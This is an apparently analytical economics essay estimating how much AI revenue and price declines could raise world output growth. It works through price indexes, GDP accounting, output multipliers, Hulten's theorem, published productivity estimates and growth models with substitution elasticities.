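*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower price decline. It matches about 21,000 posted prices for AI models to a capability scale built from benchmark scores, then uses a hedonic index, which estimates how price depends on quality and tracks the price of a fixed quality. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at a fixed quality fell about 40% a year. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%, but even the upper end is far below Korinek and McKelvey's 94%.

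Korinek and McKelvey's price index follows the cheapest model at each level of performance, which suits a buyer who switches whenever a cheaper equivalent appears. Zhu's index covers all models on sale, including the expensive ones that many customers keep using. The periods differ too. Zhu found no decline between January and July 2026, and the data did not show that the price of completing a whole task had fallen. Other studies that Zhu reviews, most of which follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score, found declines of fivefold to thirteenfold a year, and some found far faster ones. Zhu uses list prices, so the index would miss any growth in discounts to large customers.

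Zhu's approach seems better suited to measuring GDP, because GDP has to cover what people actually bought, not only the best bargain available. Benchmarks are a doubtful guide to value in either approach, because a model that scores twice as well on a mathematics test is no more useful to someone who wants help with an email. The economics blog Conversable Economist makes the same objection to Korinek and McKelvey's figures, saying that extra speed and power may be worth less and less to users beyond some point. Korinek and McKelvey themselves call the link between benchmarks and economic usefulness uncertain.

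Substituting Zhu's 40% for the 94% cuts the growth of inference output from 39-fold to about fourfold a year, even with spending still rising 2.4-fold. It also raises the required share. If AI's share of spending stays constant and its price falls 40% a year relative to other prices, AI output grows about 72%. For GWP to grow 30%, the share would then have to be 39% with the Laspeyres index, 46% with Fisher or Törnqvist and 52% with Paasche. The four indexes give similar results because prices change much less, but the required share rises from 7% to 46%. At present, disagreement about the quality of AI matters more than the choice of index formula.

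### Why official GDP shows far less

Korinek and McKelvey calculated that US growth would have been about 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the improvement in AI had passed straight into final output. They present these figures as an upper bound and do not claim that official statistics are missing anything close to that much growth. US growth in those years was unremarkable, partly because businesses buy much of the AI that developers sell, and GDP counts what those businesses produce with it.

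If a law firm earns $1,000 from clients and spends $100 of it on AI, the AI company's value added is $100 and the law firm's is $900, for a total of $1,000 of GDP. The next year, the firm again spends $100 but receives 27 times as much AI, and its clients get the same service. At the first year's prices, the AI company now produces $2,700 of output. The law firm uses $2,700 of inputs to produce $1,000 of services, so its value added is minus $1,700. Total GDP is still $1,000, which is correct because the clients are no better off. Improvements in AI raise GDP only if the firm serves its clients better or serves more of them, or if lawyers it no longer needs produce something elsewhere.

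AI sold to a final user counts directly toward GDP. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, a Bank of Italy paper by Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), sorts AI sales into the categories of the national accounts. A personal ChatGPT subscription is consumption. A defense department that runs its models on a commercial cloud adds to government spending, and a foreign firm that uses a data center in the United States adds to exports. When OpenAI rents computing to train a new model, the rent counts as investment if the company records it as research and development.

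There are no available data on how AI sales divide between final users and businesses. Carpinelli and colleagues assumed that a large share went to final users, because few firms outside the AI industry had adopted AI widely. That assumption has become harder to defend since they published in January, because much of the growth in AI revenue has come from Anthropic, whose large customers are mostly businesses.

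Imports reduce AI's measured contribution to GDP in the United States in particular. GDP counts production within a country, so when an American company buys a server assembled in Mexico, investment rises and net exports fall by the same amount, leaving US GDP unchanged. But this cannot explain a small effect on GWP, since the server counts towards Mexico's GDP and its chips towards Taiwan's. An estimate of AI's contribution to GWP based on American figures therefore needs to add the imports back.

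Official price indexes also pick up little of the improvement in quality. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics prices consumer software by following the same product from month to month. Zhu found that this method, applied to AI models, records a price decline of only about 7% a year, because most of the improvement comes from new models that enter at prices similar to those of the models they surpass. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve economists, points out that statisticians infer output from revenue in some services, so price cuts can look like lower production. The national accounts also record no sale when a chatbot is free.

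*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), another Federal Reserve study, reports price increases for memory chips and other goods that data centers need. It also reports higher software prices, perhaps partly because software now includes AI features. If those features make the software better and the price index doesn't adjust for them, the accounts record the improvement as inflation.

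Finally, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* (2026) confirms that the accounts have no separate entry for AI. AI spending is scattered across software, computers, construction, cloud services and research. In June 2026 the BEA's director, Arora (2026), promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year. Until then, economists have to choose which categories to count, and their results depend on that choice.

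### AI's measured contribution so far

Rubinton and Patro of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis observed in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (2026) that AI has so far affected measured growth mainly through investment in data centers. The table shows estimates of how much technology investment added to US growth after subtracting imports. The figures for the first three quarters of 2025 come from Carpinelli and colleagues. The two later figures come from Soto and colleagues, as reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) and its economics newsletter.

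| Quarter | Percentage points added to annualized US growth |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 0.3 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 0.6 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.2 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.14 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.73 |

The average, about 0.4 points, probably overstates AI's part in the investment, because both estimates include ordinary software and office computers. Imports also change the figure a lot from quarter to quarter. In the last quarter of 2025, the spending would have added about 0.75 points without imports, but imported equipment subtracted 0.61.

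Much of the public dispute over how much AI contributed to US growth in 2025 is about whether to subtract imports. According to Gizmodo's *AI Added Basically Zero to US Economic Growth Last Year*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman attributed 92% of growth in the first half of the year to investment in information processing equipment and software. Economists at the St. Louis Fed attributed 39% of third-quarter growth to AI-related investment. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" over the year. *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows*, from the investment firm Morningstar, falls in between, putting the contribution at 0.4 percentage points as officially measured and 0.6 after correcting for what it considers undercounting.

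Goldman Sachs economists estimated in September 2025 that AI had added $160 billion, or 0.7%, to "true" US GDP since 2022, but only $45 billion, or 0.2%, to the official figure (Lichtenberg (2025), *AI has added $160 billion to ‘true GDP’ since 2022*). Even the larger estimate amounts to only 0.3 percentage points of growth a year.

Data centers add to GDP through the computing services they produce as well as through the investment in building them, and Carpinelli and colleagues expect the services to become as important as the construction. They calculate that a high-end rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building, and rents for $6.6–10.1 million a year. Operating costs are only about $0.2 million, so a fully used rack pays for itself within about a year. If most data centers earned similar returns and sold largely to final users, their yearly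 output would be of the same order of magnitude as the investment in them.

This calculation depends on rental prices and on nearly full use, and either could fall as more data centers open. The output of particular industries gives it some support. Computer manufacturing, data processing and computer systems design together added about 0.5 percentage points to US growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, slightly more than technology investment did. But those industries do much besides AI.

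The most recent overall estimate comes from *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026), which uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to simulate the US economy with and without the data center boom. Spending on data centers and their equipment has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of US GDP, which is 1.3% of GDP above the earlier trend. In the simulation, the boom raises GDP by only about 0.3%, because Furman assumes that three-quarters of the extra spending goes to imports, and because interest rates rise in response to the added demand, which discourages other investment. The increase is about 0.6% when the simulation includes the accompanying rise in share prices, which makes households richer and more willing to spend.

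These percentages are gains in the level of output, not in its growth rate. The extra spending began in mid-2024, so a 0.3% gain by the third quarter of 2026 means a little over 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year. If spending settles at the rate Furman expects for the end of 2026, the gain builds to about 0.45% by the end of 2028 and then levels off. After that, data center spending would continue at hundreds of billions of dollars a year but would no longer raise growth through this channel.

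Imports don't need to be subtracted when calculating world growth. The extra American spending of 1.3% of GDP is about $440 billion, or 0.36% of GWP. Even if none of it displaced other production, it would have added less than 0.2 percentage points a year to world growth since mid-2024.

Furman's simulation covers only demand. More demand cannot raise growth for long in an economy already near full employment, so a tenfold acceleration would have to come from greater productive capacity. Furman believes AI has begun to raise productivity slightly but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues also find small effects so far. US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but most of the pickup came before generative AI was widely used.

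Soto and colleagues looked for the effect in the industries most exposed to AI, such as information, finance and professional services. Productivity there has grown faster than in construction or hospitality, although this was already true before generative AI. They would consider a widening gap an early sign that AI is raising productivity across the economy, but they had not found one by July 2026.

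## How much output comes with each dollar of AI revenue

The accounting rule, in its simplest form, treats each new dollar of AI revenue as one new dollar of output, but the real amount depends on what customers do with the AI. A chemist who pays $20 for an AI analysis may save a month of laboratory work. But if a student cancels a $20 tutoring service and spends the money on a slightly better chatbot, AI revenue rises by $20 while world output barely rises.

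The output multiplier, m, is the number of dollars of extra world output that come with one extra dollar of AI revenue. It includes output in the AI industry and everywhere else, minus whatever the AI displaced. If yearly AI revenue rises by ΔR and GWP starts the year at Y, world growth is

g = r + m·ΔR / Y,

where r is the growth that would have happened anyway, about 3%.

On a GWP of $120 trillion, going from 3% growth to 30% takes $32.4 trillion of extra output in a single year. AI revenue therefore has to rise by $32.4 trillion divided by m. If revenue triples over the year, two-thirds of the year-end figure is new, which gives these requirements:

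| Output multiplier | AI revenue at the start of the year | AI revenue at the end of the year | Year-end revenue as a share of starting GWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16 trillion | $49 trillion | 40% |
| 3 | $5.4 trillion | $16 trillion | 13.5% |
| 10 | $1.6 trillion | $4.9 trillion | 4% |

With m = 1, the starting revenue is almost the same as the 14% of GWP that the accounting rule gives when AI output triples. With m = 10, the starting revenue is a tenth as large, which is still eight times current AI revenue.

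The speed of revenue growth makes less difference. With m = 10, revenue would have to end the year at $6.5 trillion if it doubled and at $3.6 trillion if it grew tenfold.

The multiplier, m, can change from year to year. If AI models improved greatly while customers' spending stayed the same, output would rise without extra revenue, and no finite value of m would describe the result. An estimate based on today's customers may also be wrong for later ones, who will use different models for different work.

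### AI that replaces paid work

Suppose a firm pays workers $100 to do a task, then switches to an AI system that does it equally well for a price P. Assume that this price equals the AI's resource cost, so the electricity, chips and engineers' time behind it would have produced P dollars of something else. Assume also that the workers find new jobs in which they again produce $100. The firm still gets its task done, the workers produce another $100 elsewhere, and the world gives up P dollars of other output. The gain is $100 − P on revenue of P, so

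m = (100 − P) / P.

At a price of $80, the gain is $20 and the multiplier m is 0.25. At $10, the gain is $90 and m is 9. AI must cost half as much as the workers for m to be 1, and about an eleventh as much for m to be 10.

AI that is only a fifth cheaper than people could not produce a tenfold acceleration this way, because with m = 0.25, AI revenue would have to rise by $130 trillion in one year, which is more than GWP. Some existing automation also offers only small gains over the workers it replaces. Brown, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes self-checkout kiosks and automated customer service as "so-so technologies", economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's term for technologies that replace workers without raising productivity much.

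If the displaced workers stay idle, output doesn't rise however cheap the AI is, because the firm's task gets done as before, the workers produce nothing, and the AI uses resources that would otherwise have made something else. If the workers find jobs in which they produce only $60, output falls by $20 when the AI costs $80 but rises by $50 when it costs $10. Cheap AI can therefore raise output even when many of the people it replaces end up in worse jobs.

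A tenfold acceleration would require a great deal of this re-employment. If AI costs $10 for every $100 of labour it replaces, AI revenue would have to rise by $3.6 trillion, and AI would replace $36 trillion of labour within the year. That is half of all labour income if workers earn about 60% of GWP. The people who had been doing that work would all need equally productive jobs by the end of the year, and another large group would need them the next year for growth to continue at 30%.

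The example also assumes that AI companies charge only what the AI costs to provide. Suppose a system costs $10 to run and its developer, having no competitors, charges $80. The world still gains $90, but on revenue of $80, so m is about 1.1. If competitors then force the price down to $10, AI revenue falls by seven-eighths while output stays the same, and a forecaster who watched only revenue could mistake the price cut for a fall in output.

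Much AI use doesn't replace anyone. A shop owner might pay $10 for an AI-written market report. A consultant would have charged $100 for it, but the owner would have paid at most $15. The gain is then $5, and m is 0.5. Cheaper AI leads to more purchases like this, so comparing its price with a professional's wage tends to overstate m.

### Hulten's theorem and large improvements

To estimate how an improvement in one industry affects the whole economy, economists often use a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. It concerns an industry's productivity, meaning how much it produces from given inputs. In the notation of Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, the theorem is

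change in log output = λ × change in log productivity,

where λ is the industry's sales divided by GDP. If an industry with sales of 4% of GDP becomes 10% more productive, GDP rises by about 0.4%.

The industry can now make the same output with about 10% fewer inputs. In an efficient economy, an input's price equals the value it would add if used elsewhere, so the freed inputs are worth about 10% of the industry's sales. This result doesn't depend on who buys the industry's products or how they use them.

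The theorem uses sales, so AI revenue is the right input. With AI revenue now at 0.17% of GWP, a 10% rise in the AI industry's productivity would add less than 0.02% to GWP.

For large changes, the theorem can be badly wrong. Baqaee and Farhi compare Walmart with electricity production, each with sales of roughly 4% of US GDP. The theorem implies that equal productivity losses in the two would do equal damage. But losing most of its Walmart stores would hurt a country far less than losing most of its electricity, because people could shop elsewhere.

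The theorem is exact for very small changes, where current prices are a good guide to what a little more or less of something is worth. Larger changes shift prices and spending shares, and therefore λ. When oil became scarce in the 1970s, spending on it rose as a share of the economy. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that allowing for this shift raises the estimated damage to world output from 0.23% to 0.61%.

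With improvements, the error usually goes the other way. An example is an industry that makes up 2% of the economy, under two extreme assumptions about its customers. The first is that they always spend the same share of their money on its products, the only case where Hulten's formula stays exact. The second is that they need its products in fixed proportion to everything else, as a car needs four wheels.

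| Rise in the industry's productivity | Gain in total output with constant spending shares | Gain in total output with fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19% | 0.18% |
| Tenfold | 4.7% | 1.8% |
| Thousandfold | 15% | 2.0% |

The two assumptions give almost the same answer for the small improvement, but for the thousandfold improvement, one answer is seven times the other.

Under fixed proportions, making an industry's products free saves only the resources the industry used. If those were a fraction x of the economy's resources, total output can rise to at most 1/(1 − x) times its former level. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* applies this limit to AI. Automating the whole software industry, which is 2% of the economy, would raise GDP by about 2%. Automating all cognitive labour, which is 30%, would raise it by a little over 40%, or about 3.5% a year if the change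 took a decade. For 30% growth in one year, AI would have to free about 21% of the economy's resources within that year.

The essay adds that AI could exceed the limit by improving industries it doesn't automate, for instance through new scientific ideas. Baqaee and Farhi note that industries mostly complement each other, while firms within an industry mostly compete. An excellent new model can therefore take most of a rival developer's customers and multiply its own revenue, yet add only modestly to the whole economy, because other industries still limit what customers can do with it (the bottleneck effect).

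### Acemoglu's estimate

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) is the best-known application of Hulten's theorem to AI. It calculates the gain in total factor productivity by multiplying the share of tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on those tasks.

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists the inputs to an estimate of AI's effect on productivity. AI could affect about 20% of US work tasks, and firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. AI saves 27% of labour costs on these tasks. Labour makes up a little under 60% of total costs, so AI saves about 15% of the total cost of each task. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07% a year.

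Acemoglu considers even this too high, because the early experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success. Allowing for harder tasks lowers the ten-year gain to less than 0.53%. A tenfold acceleration needs an extra 27 percentage points of growth every year, almost 400 times the yearly gain implied by Acemoglu's higher figure.

The output multiplier can be large even when the total gain is small. If a firm saves $27 on a $100 task after paying $2 for the AI, m is 13.5. Acemoglu's total is small because his inputs include few tasks and a moderate saving on each. Economists who chose other inputs got very different results. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, for instance, used the same formula with inputs based on their own reading of the research and found a median gain of 0.68% a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's.

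Anthropic used the method in November 2025 with data from 100,000 conversations with Claude. Claude estimated how long each task took with AI and how long it would have taken a professional without it. By these estimates, AI cut the time by about 80%. If everyone adopted the models of that time over ten years, US labour productivity would grow an extra 1.8% a year and total factor productivity an extra 1.1%, about 15 times Acemoglu's figure.

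The time saved per task seems to explain only part of the gap, although *AI Economics* (2026), a comparison of the two studies, attributes all of it to that. Anthropic measures gains in logarithms, so an 80% time saving counts as about 1.6, compared with Acemoglu's 0.27, which explains a factor of six. Most of the remaining factor of two and a half must come from the number of tasks. Anthropic assumed that AI would spread to every worker who does a task seen in its data, whereas Acemoglu assumed that automating most exposed tasks would not be profitable.

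Anthropic's estimates of time savings are probably too high because they leave out the time people spend checking and correcting Claude's work after the conversation ends. In the randomized trials that Anthropic cites, savings were 56%, 40%, 26%, 14% and in one case negative, although those trials often used older models. Anthropic tested Claude's estimates of how long tasks take against records of real software tasks and found them only slightly less accurate than the developers' own. But it had no comparable records of how much time AI saves.

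Failed tasks also reduce the gain. The Decoder reports that Anthropic later measured how often Claude succeeded and cut its productivity estimate by about half. In requests that businesses sent through Anthropic's API, Claude succeeded at about 60% of tasks shorter than an hour and 45% of tasks longer than five hours.

Newer models can do more, so both sets of inputs are out of date, but the formula still gives a sense of scale. With Acemoglu's 27% saving, applying AI to every task would raise productivity only once, by about 15%. To bring growth near 30%, AI would have to make work several times cheaper across a large part of the economy within a year or two. Hulten's theorem would not describe changes that large well.

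Acemoglu's calculation also leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of invention. Cunningham summarizes a 2023 article by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek that includes this effect. If AI made cognitive workers 30% more productive, and they earned 60% of all wages, output would rise 18%. The article spreads this gain over ten years and adds one percentage point of growth a year for faster innovation, which continues after the ten years. Output nearly doubles in 20 years in this scenario, which is a large effect by ordinary standards but amounts to growth of less than 4% a year.

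*The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, in the White House's 2026 economic report, collects estimates of how much AI will raise GDP. The lowest is Acemoglu's, at 0.9–1.6% over ten years once extra investment is included. The highest, from the Bank for International Settlements, is 20–45%, which is still less than four percentage points a year. All the estimates assume that AI only partly replaces human labour.

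The White House chapter argues that AI investment seems to have already ruled out the lowest estimates, since it added 1.3 percentage points to annualized US growth in the first half of 2025. The argument confuses spending on data centers and equipment, which accounts for the 1.3 points, with the productivity gains from using AI that Acemoglu estimates.

### Evidence for a high multiplier

People who expect a high multiplier often cite a 2004 estimate by the economist William Nordhaus. According to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, NBER's summary of the research, he found that innovators in US business since the Second World War had kept about 2.2% of the total benefit of their innovations. Customers received almost all the rest, mainly through lower prices.

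Nordhaus was partly testing whether dot-com boom share prices made sense. Suppose that "new economy" firms produced 5% of output and their productivity growth jumped from 5% to 15% a year after 1995. The $6 trillion rise in their market value by 2000 would then have been about right if they could keep 90% of the benefit. The historical record suggested they would keep far less.

Each dollar of AI revenue probably brings much less than $45 of output, which is roughly the figure obtained by dividing 100% by 2.2%. At that ratio, present AI revenue of $200 billion would account for $9 trillion of output, or 7.5% of GWP, and the growth statistics show no sign of an effect anywhere near that size.

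One mistake in this calculation is applying Nordhaus's 2.2% to revenue, when he measured only profits above the normal return on investment. Suppose an AI company has revenue of $100 and makes $2 of such profit after paying for computing and staff. If the $2 is 2.2% of the total benefit, that benefit is about $91, or $0.91 per dollar of revenue. If the company makes $10 of such profit, the benefit is about $4.50 per dollar of revenue. The same 2.2% can therefore imply very different amounts of output per dollar of revenue, and it gives no sensible answer for a company that makes losses.

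The estimate also covers an innovation's whole life. Innovators at first keep about 7% of the benefit, and Nordhaus assumed that this share shrinks by about a fifth each year as competitors copy the innovation. An innovation worth $100 a year would earn its inventor $7 in the first year and about $2.30 in the sixth, while the public kept benefiting. World output growth in a given year depends on the benefits that arrive that year, not on the total over several decades.

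Finally, 2.2% is an average across all kinds of innovation, many of which nobody could patent or keep secret. AI developers can charge for every use of a model, which may let them keep more of its value, though strong competition between them may reduce their share. Nordhaus's result makes it plausible that customers gain more from AI than developers earn, but we can't use it to work out how much more.

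Anthropic's conversation data provide more direct evidence. The average task would have cost about $55 in professional wages, so an 80% time saving is worth $44. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and completes five such tasks each month would save $220, a net gain of $200 and a multiplier of 10. Many subscribers use AI far more than that.

This calculation probably overstates the gain for most users. It values their time at a professional's wage, even for work they would never have paid a professional to do, and it assumes that they spend the saved hours on equally productive work. An employee who finishes a report early and goes home is better off, but GDP doesn't rise. Subscriptions are only part of AI revenue. A software company that pays thousands of dollars a month in usage fees for each programmer needs much larger savings to reach the same multiplier.

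### Greenblatt's calculation

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated when AI might account for a fifth of US output, assuming that each dollar of AI revenue comes with ten dollars of output. US GDP was about $30 trillion, so a fifth was $6 trillion a year. AI companies would need $600 billion of annual revenue from American customers to reach that level.

Greenblatt put AI companies' 2025 revenue at about $20 billion, half of it American, and noted that it had roughly tripled each year. At that pace, the American half would grow 60-fold, from $10 billion to $600 billion, in just under four years, so AI would reach a fifth of US GDP in the first half of 2029.

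Most of the increase would come in the last year, when revenue would rise from $200 billion to $600 billion. Multiplying the extra $400 billion by ten gives $4 trillion of new output, or 13% of a $30 trillion economy. Greenblatt rounded this to growth of about 10%.

That is much faster than the US economy has grown in recent decades, but only a third of the 30% in the growth definition. With a multiplier of ten, a $30 trillion economy would need AI revenue to triple to about $1.2 trillion in a year to add 27 points of growth. That is twice Greenblatt's figure, but revenue that triples every year would reach it less than eight months after reaching his, so even a large error in the target moves the date by only a few months.

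Greenblatt accepted that the multiplier might be only three or five, and calculated that this would delay the result by up to a year. The required revenue changes far more. With a multiplier of three, AI companies would need $2 trillion from American customers, or almost 7% of US GDP, compared with 2% for a multiplier of ten.

Greenblatt chose ten because AI companies capture only part of the value they create, but offered no measurement to support that figure. Greenblatt also said it could be lower because some AI revenue replaces other companies' revenue without adding much value.

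Greenblatt was no more confident in the revenue trend, and did not much like extrapolating revenue to forecast AI's economic importance. Progress in AI could stall, investors could hold back, or chip factories could reach full capacity around 2029. Revenue could also grow faster than the trend if better models kept opening up new uses, or if AI helped companies adopt it. Greenblatt thought growth would probably slow, and gave about a 35% chance that revenue would match or exceed the trend until it reached $600 billion before 2030.

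Revenue has so far grown faster than Greenblatt assumed. OpenAI and Anthropic added $100 billion to their combined run rate between the start of 2026 and the autumn. With a multiplier of ten, that increase would have come with $1 trillion of extra yearly output, or 0.8% of GWP. Yet world growth in 2026 looks ordinary, and measured productivity gains from AI are small. With a multiplier of three, the extra output would be 0.25% of GWP, which could easily go unnoticed among the other causes of growth.

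This comparison makes a present multiplier of ten unlikely but doesn't rule it out. Something else may have slowed the world economy by a similar amount, or official statistics may have missed part of the gain. Firms may also pay for AI a year or two before they reorganize their work enough to benefit from it. In that case the multiplier would look low while AI revenue was growing fastest, then rise as the delayed gains arrived.

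## What growth models imply about AI's share of income

A multiplier estimated from today's AI use may be wrong once AI is abundant, because the value of one more unit of AI depends on how much the economy already has. Growth models replace the fixed multiplier with a rule for how AI combines with labour, buildings and other inputs. This rule determines both how much output AI adds and what share of income it earns, and one can rise while the other falls.

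### The elasticity of substitution

Suppose an economy produces its output, Y, from two inputs: AI services, X, and everything else, Z. A standard formula is

Y = [a·X^ρ + (1 − a)·Z^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The constant a sets how much AI matters. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to other inputs, firms use about σ% more of it relative to them. Firms can readily switch to AI when σ is above 1, but when it is below 1 they need both inputs, as a restaurant needs both cooks and stoves, and the scarcer one limits output.

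In a competitive market, a unit of AI earns what it adds to output, which is a·(Y/X)^(1 − ρ). Multiplying by X and dividing by Y gives AI's share of income:

s = a·(X/Y)^ρ.

If AI grows faster than output, this share rises when σ is above 1 and falls when σ is below 1.

If AI earns 10% of income and its quantity rises tenfold while other inputs stay the same, output grows by a factor of (0.1·10^ρ + 0.9)^(1/ρ), or 10^0.1 when σ is exactly 1.

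| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in output | AI's share of income afterwards | Change in AI's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 13% | 2.3% | Falls by 74% |
| 1 | 26% | 10% | Rises by 26% |
| 2 | 48% | 26% | Almost quadruples |

With an elasticity of 0.6, AI makes the economy 13% larger while AI companies lose three-quarters of their income.

Even an infinite amount of AI would raise the low-elasticity economy's output by only 17%, because the other inputs would still be scarce (the bottleneck effect). If the other inputs grow 3% in a year, 30% growth requires about five times as much AI with an elasticity of 2 and about eleven times as much with an elasticity of 1. With an elasticity of 0.6, no amount of AI is enough unless its share of income starts at 14% or more.

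Nobody has a good estimate of this elasticity for advanced AI. For capital in general, such as machines, buildings and software, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025) concludes that the elasticity of substitution with labour is at most 1 today. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a recent estimate of 0.4–0.5. These figures are based on machines that could do only some of what people do, so they may not apply to AI that can do nearly all of it.

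### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that computers were already replacing other inputs easily enough to speed up growth. He dated the singularity to when growth passes 20% a year.

Nordhaus considered two ways growth could explode. Consumers might spend a growing share of their money on the goods that are getting cheaper fastest, such as electronics. Or firms might replace labour with information capital, such as computers and software, which would help produce more information capital. In a simulation of the second route, with an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 and capital that improved 10% a year, growth took about 70 years to explode. It passed 20% a year when capital's share of income reached about 80%.

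Consumer spending showed no such shift. Between 1929 and 2012, goods whose relative prices rose tended to take a larger share of spending, which is what an elasticity below 1 would produce. The pattern reversed after 1990, but too weakly to rule out chance. For the second route, Nordhaus applied six tests to American data:

| Sign of a coming singularity | What the data showed | Present? |
|---|---|---|
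| Productivity growth speeds up | It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014 and drifted slightly downward | No |
| Capital's share of income rises | It rose almost half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Yes |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | The decline slowed from 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% | No |
| Capital grows much faster than output | It grew slightly more slowly | No |
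| Information capital takes a growing share of all capital | Its share rose, mostly because of software and research | Yes |
| Wage growth speeds up | It slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% | No |

The two positive results use current-dollar shares, so errors in price indexes hardly affect them. But the rise in information capital was uneven. Information processing equipment grew from 1.8% of private capital in 1960 to 4.5% in 1990, then fell to 3.7% in 2012. Intellectual property, which includes software and research, rose from 2.8% to 4.6% and then 6.4% in the same years.

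Nordhaus extended both trends and found that capital's share of income would reach 80% around 2100, while information capital would take more than a century to dominate the capital stock. The first projection is linear, so it is poorly suited to dating a process that is supposed to accelerate. It may also overstate the effect of computers, since housing and measurement problems could explain part of the rise in capital's share.

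Trammell and Korinek report that extending the tests to 2025 does not change the conclusions. According to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), combined capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle was 0.6% of US GDP in 2022 and is forecast to reach 2.4% in 2026. This increase should raise information capital's share, though a few years of heavy spending change the total capital stock only slowly.

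### Why automation can leave the share unchanged

Machines have been taking over human tasks since the Industrial Revolution, yet growth in rich countries has stayed near 2% per person for more than a century. An early model of automation by the economist Joseph Zeira cannot easily explain this. In that model, output per person grows at

g / (1 − α),

where g is the growth of technology and α is capital's share of income. Automation raises α. With technology growing 1.3% a year, a capital share of one-third gives growth of about 2%, and growth of 30% would take a capital share of almost 96%. As Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the model implies that growth and capital's share should both have risen as automation spread, but both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century.

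Aghion, Jones and Jones resolve the conflict by adding the bottleneck effect. Suppose AI takes over translation and then bookkeeping. Each new task adds to what firms spend on AI, but translation becomes so cheap that its share of spending shrinks, and the same later happens to bookkeeping. They show that these two forces can balance, so that growth stays steady and capital's share settles well below 100% even when machines do nearly everything.

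In Trammell and Korinek's version of this model, automation has the same effect as making workers more productive. When machines take over half of the tasks people still do, the same workers can spend twice as much time on each remaining task. If people still do a fraction u of all tasks, their effective productivity is proportional to u^(1/(σ − 1)), where σ is now the elasticity between tasks. With an elasticity of 0.6, productivity grows 2% a year if machines take over 0.8% of the remaining human tasks each year. For productivity to grow 30% a year, machines would have to take over 10% of those tasks each year, and the capital stock would have to keep up.

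Jones and Tonetti use a similar model to measure past automation. They estimate that capital's productivity on a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour's. Most of the benefit came from moving more tasks to these fast-improving machines. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have occurred. One input is shaky because they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks had been automated in each year, a step they call "heroic".

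In their forecasts, automation also speeds up research, which in turn produces more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to automate as quickly as the computer industry has, income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. In both cases, the tasks that people still do, the "weak links", hold growth back for decades, and growth explodes only once the last of them are automated.

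Computers illustrate how this could affect AI revenue. The number of transistors in a pocket device has risen about 100 million-fold since the early 1970s. Yet according to the talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), information technology's share of US value added has stayed between roughly 3% and 4.5% since the mid-1980s. Falling prices offset most of the growth in quantity.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links. Economists treat them as a serious constraint, while many AI researchers expect AI to remove them. The historical evidence supports the economists as long as some important tasks still need people. It is much less useful for predicting how long that will remain true, because no earlier machine could learn such a wide range of work.

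### When machines can do every task

If AI and robots could do everything people do, labour would no longer be a bottleneck. In the simplest case, which Trammell and Korinek use to explain the result, machines and people are perfect substitutes:

Y = A·K + B·L.

K is the number of machines and L is the number of workers. Each machine produces A and each worker produces B. Machines can also build machines, so we can read A as the number of machines one machine could build in a year if it did nothing else. This makes output grow exponentially even if technology doesn't improve. If A rises, growth keeps speeding up.

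Labour's share of income is B·L / (A·K + B·L), which falls towards zero as machines multiply. Suppose people produce $72 trillion a year and machines $48 trillion, and machine output doubles every year while human output stays the same. After five years, people would still earn $72 trillion a year, but that would be less than 5% of the world's income.

Wages could rise quickly even if labour's share of income falls. If machines are close but imperfect substitutes for workers, people still have useful work to do, and abundant capital makes that work more valuable. In Nordhaus's simulation, wages eventually grow 200% a year while labour's share shrinks to almost nothing. But wages can also fall, for instance if firms move equipment from human workers to robots or if land becomes scarce.

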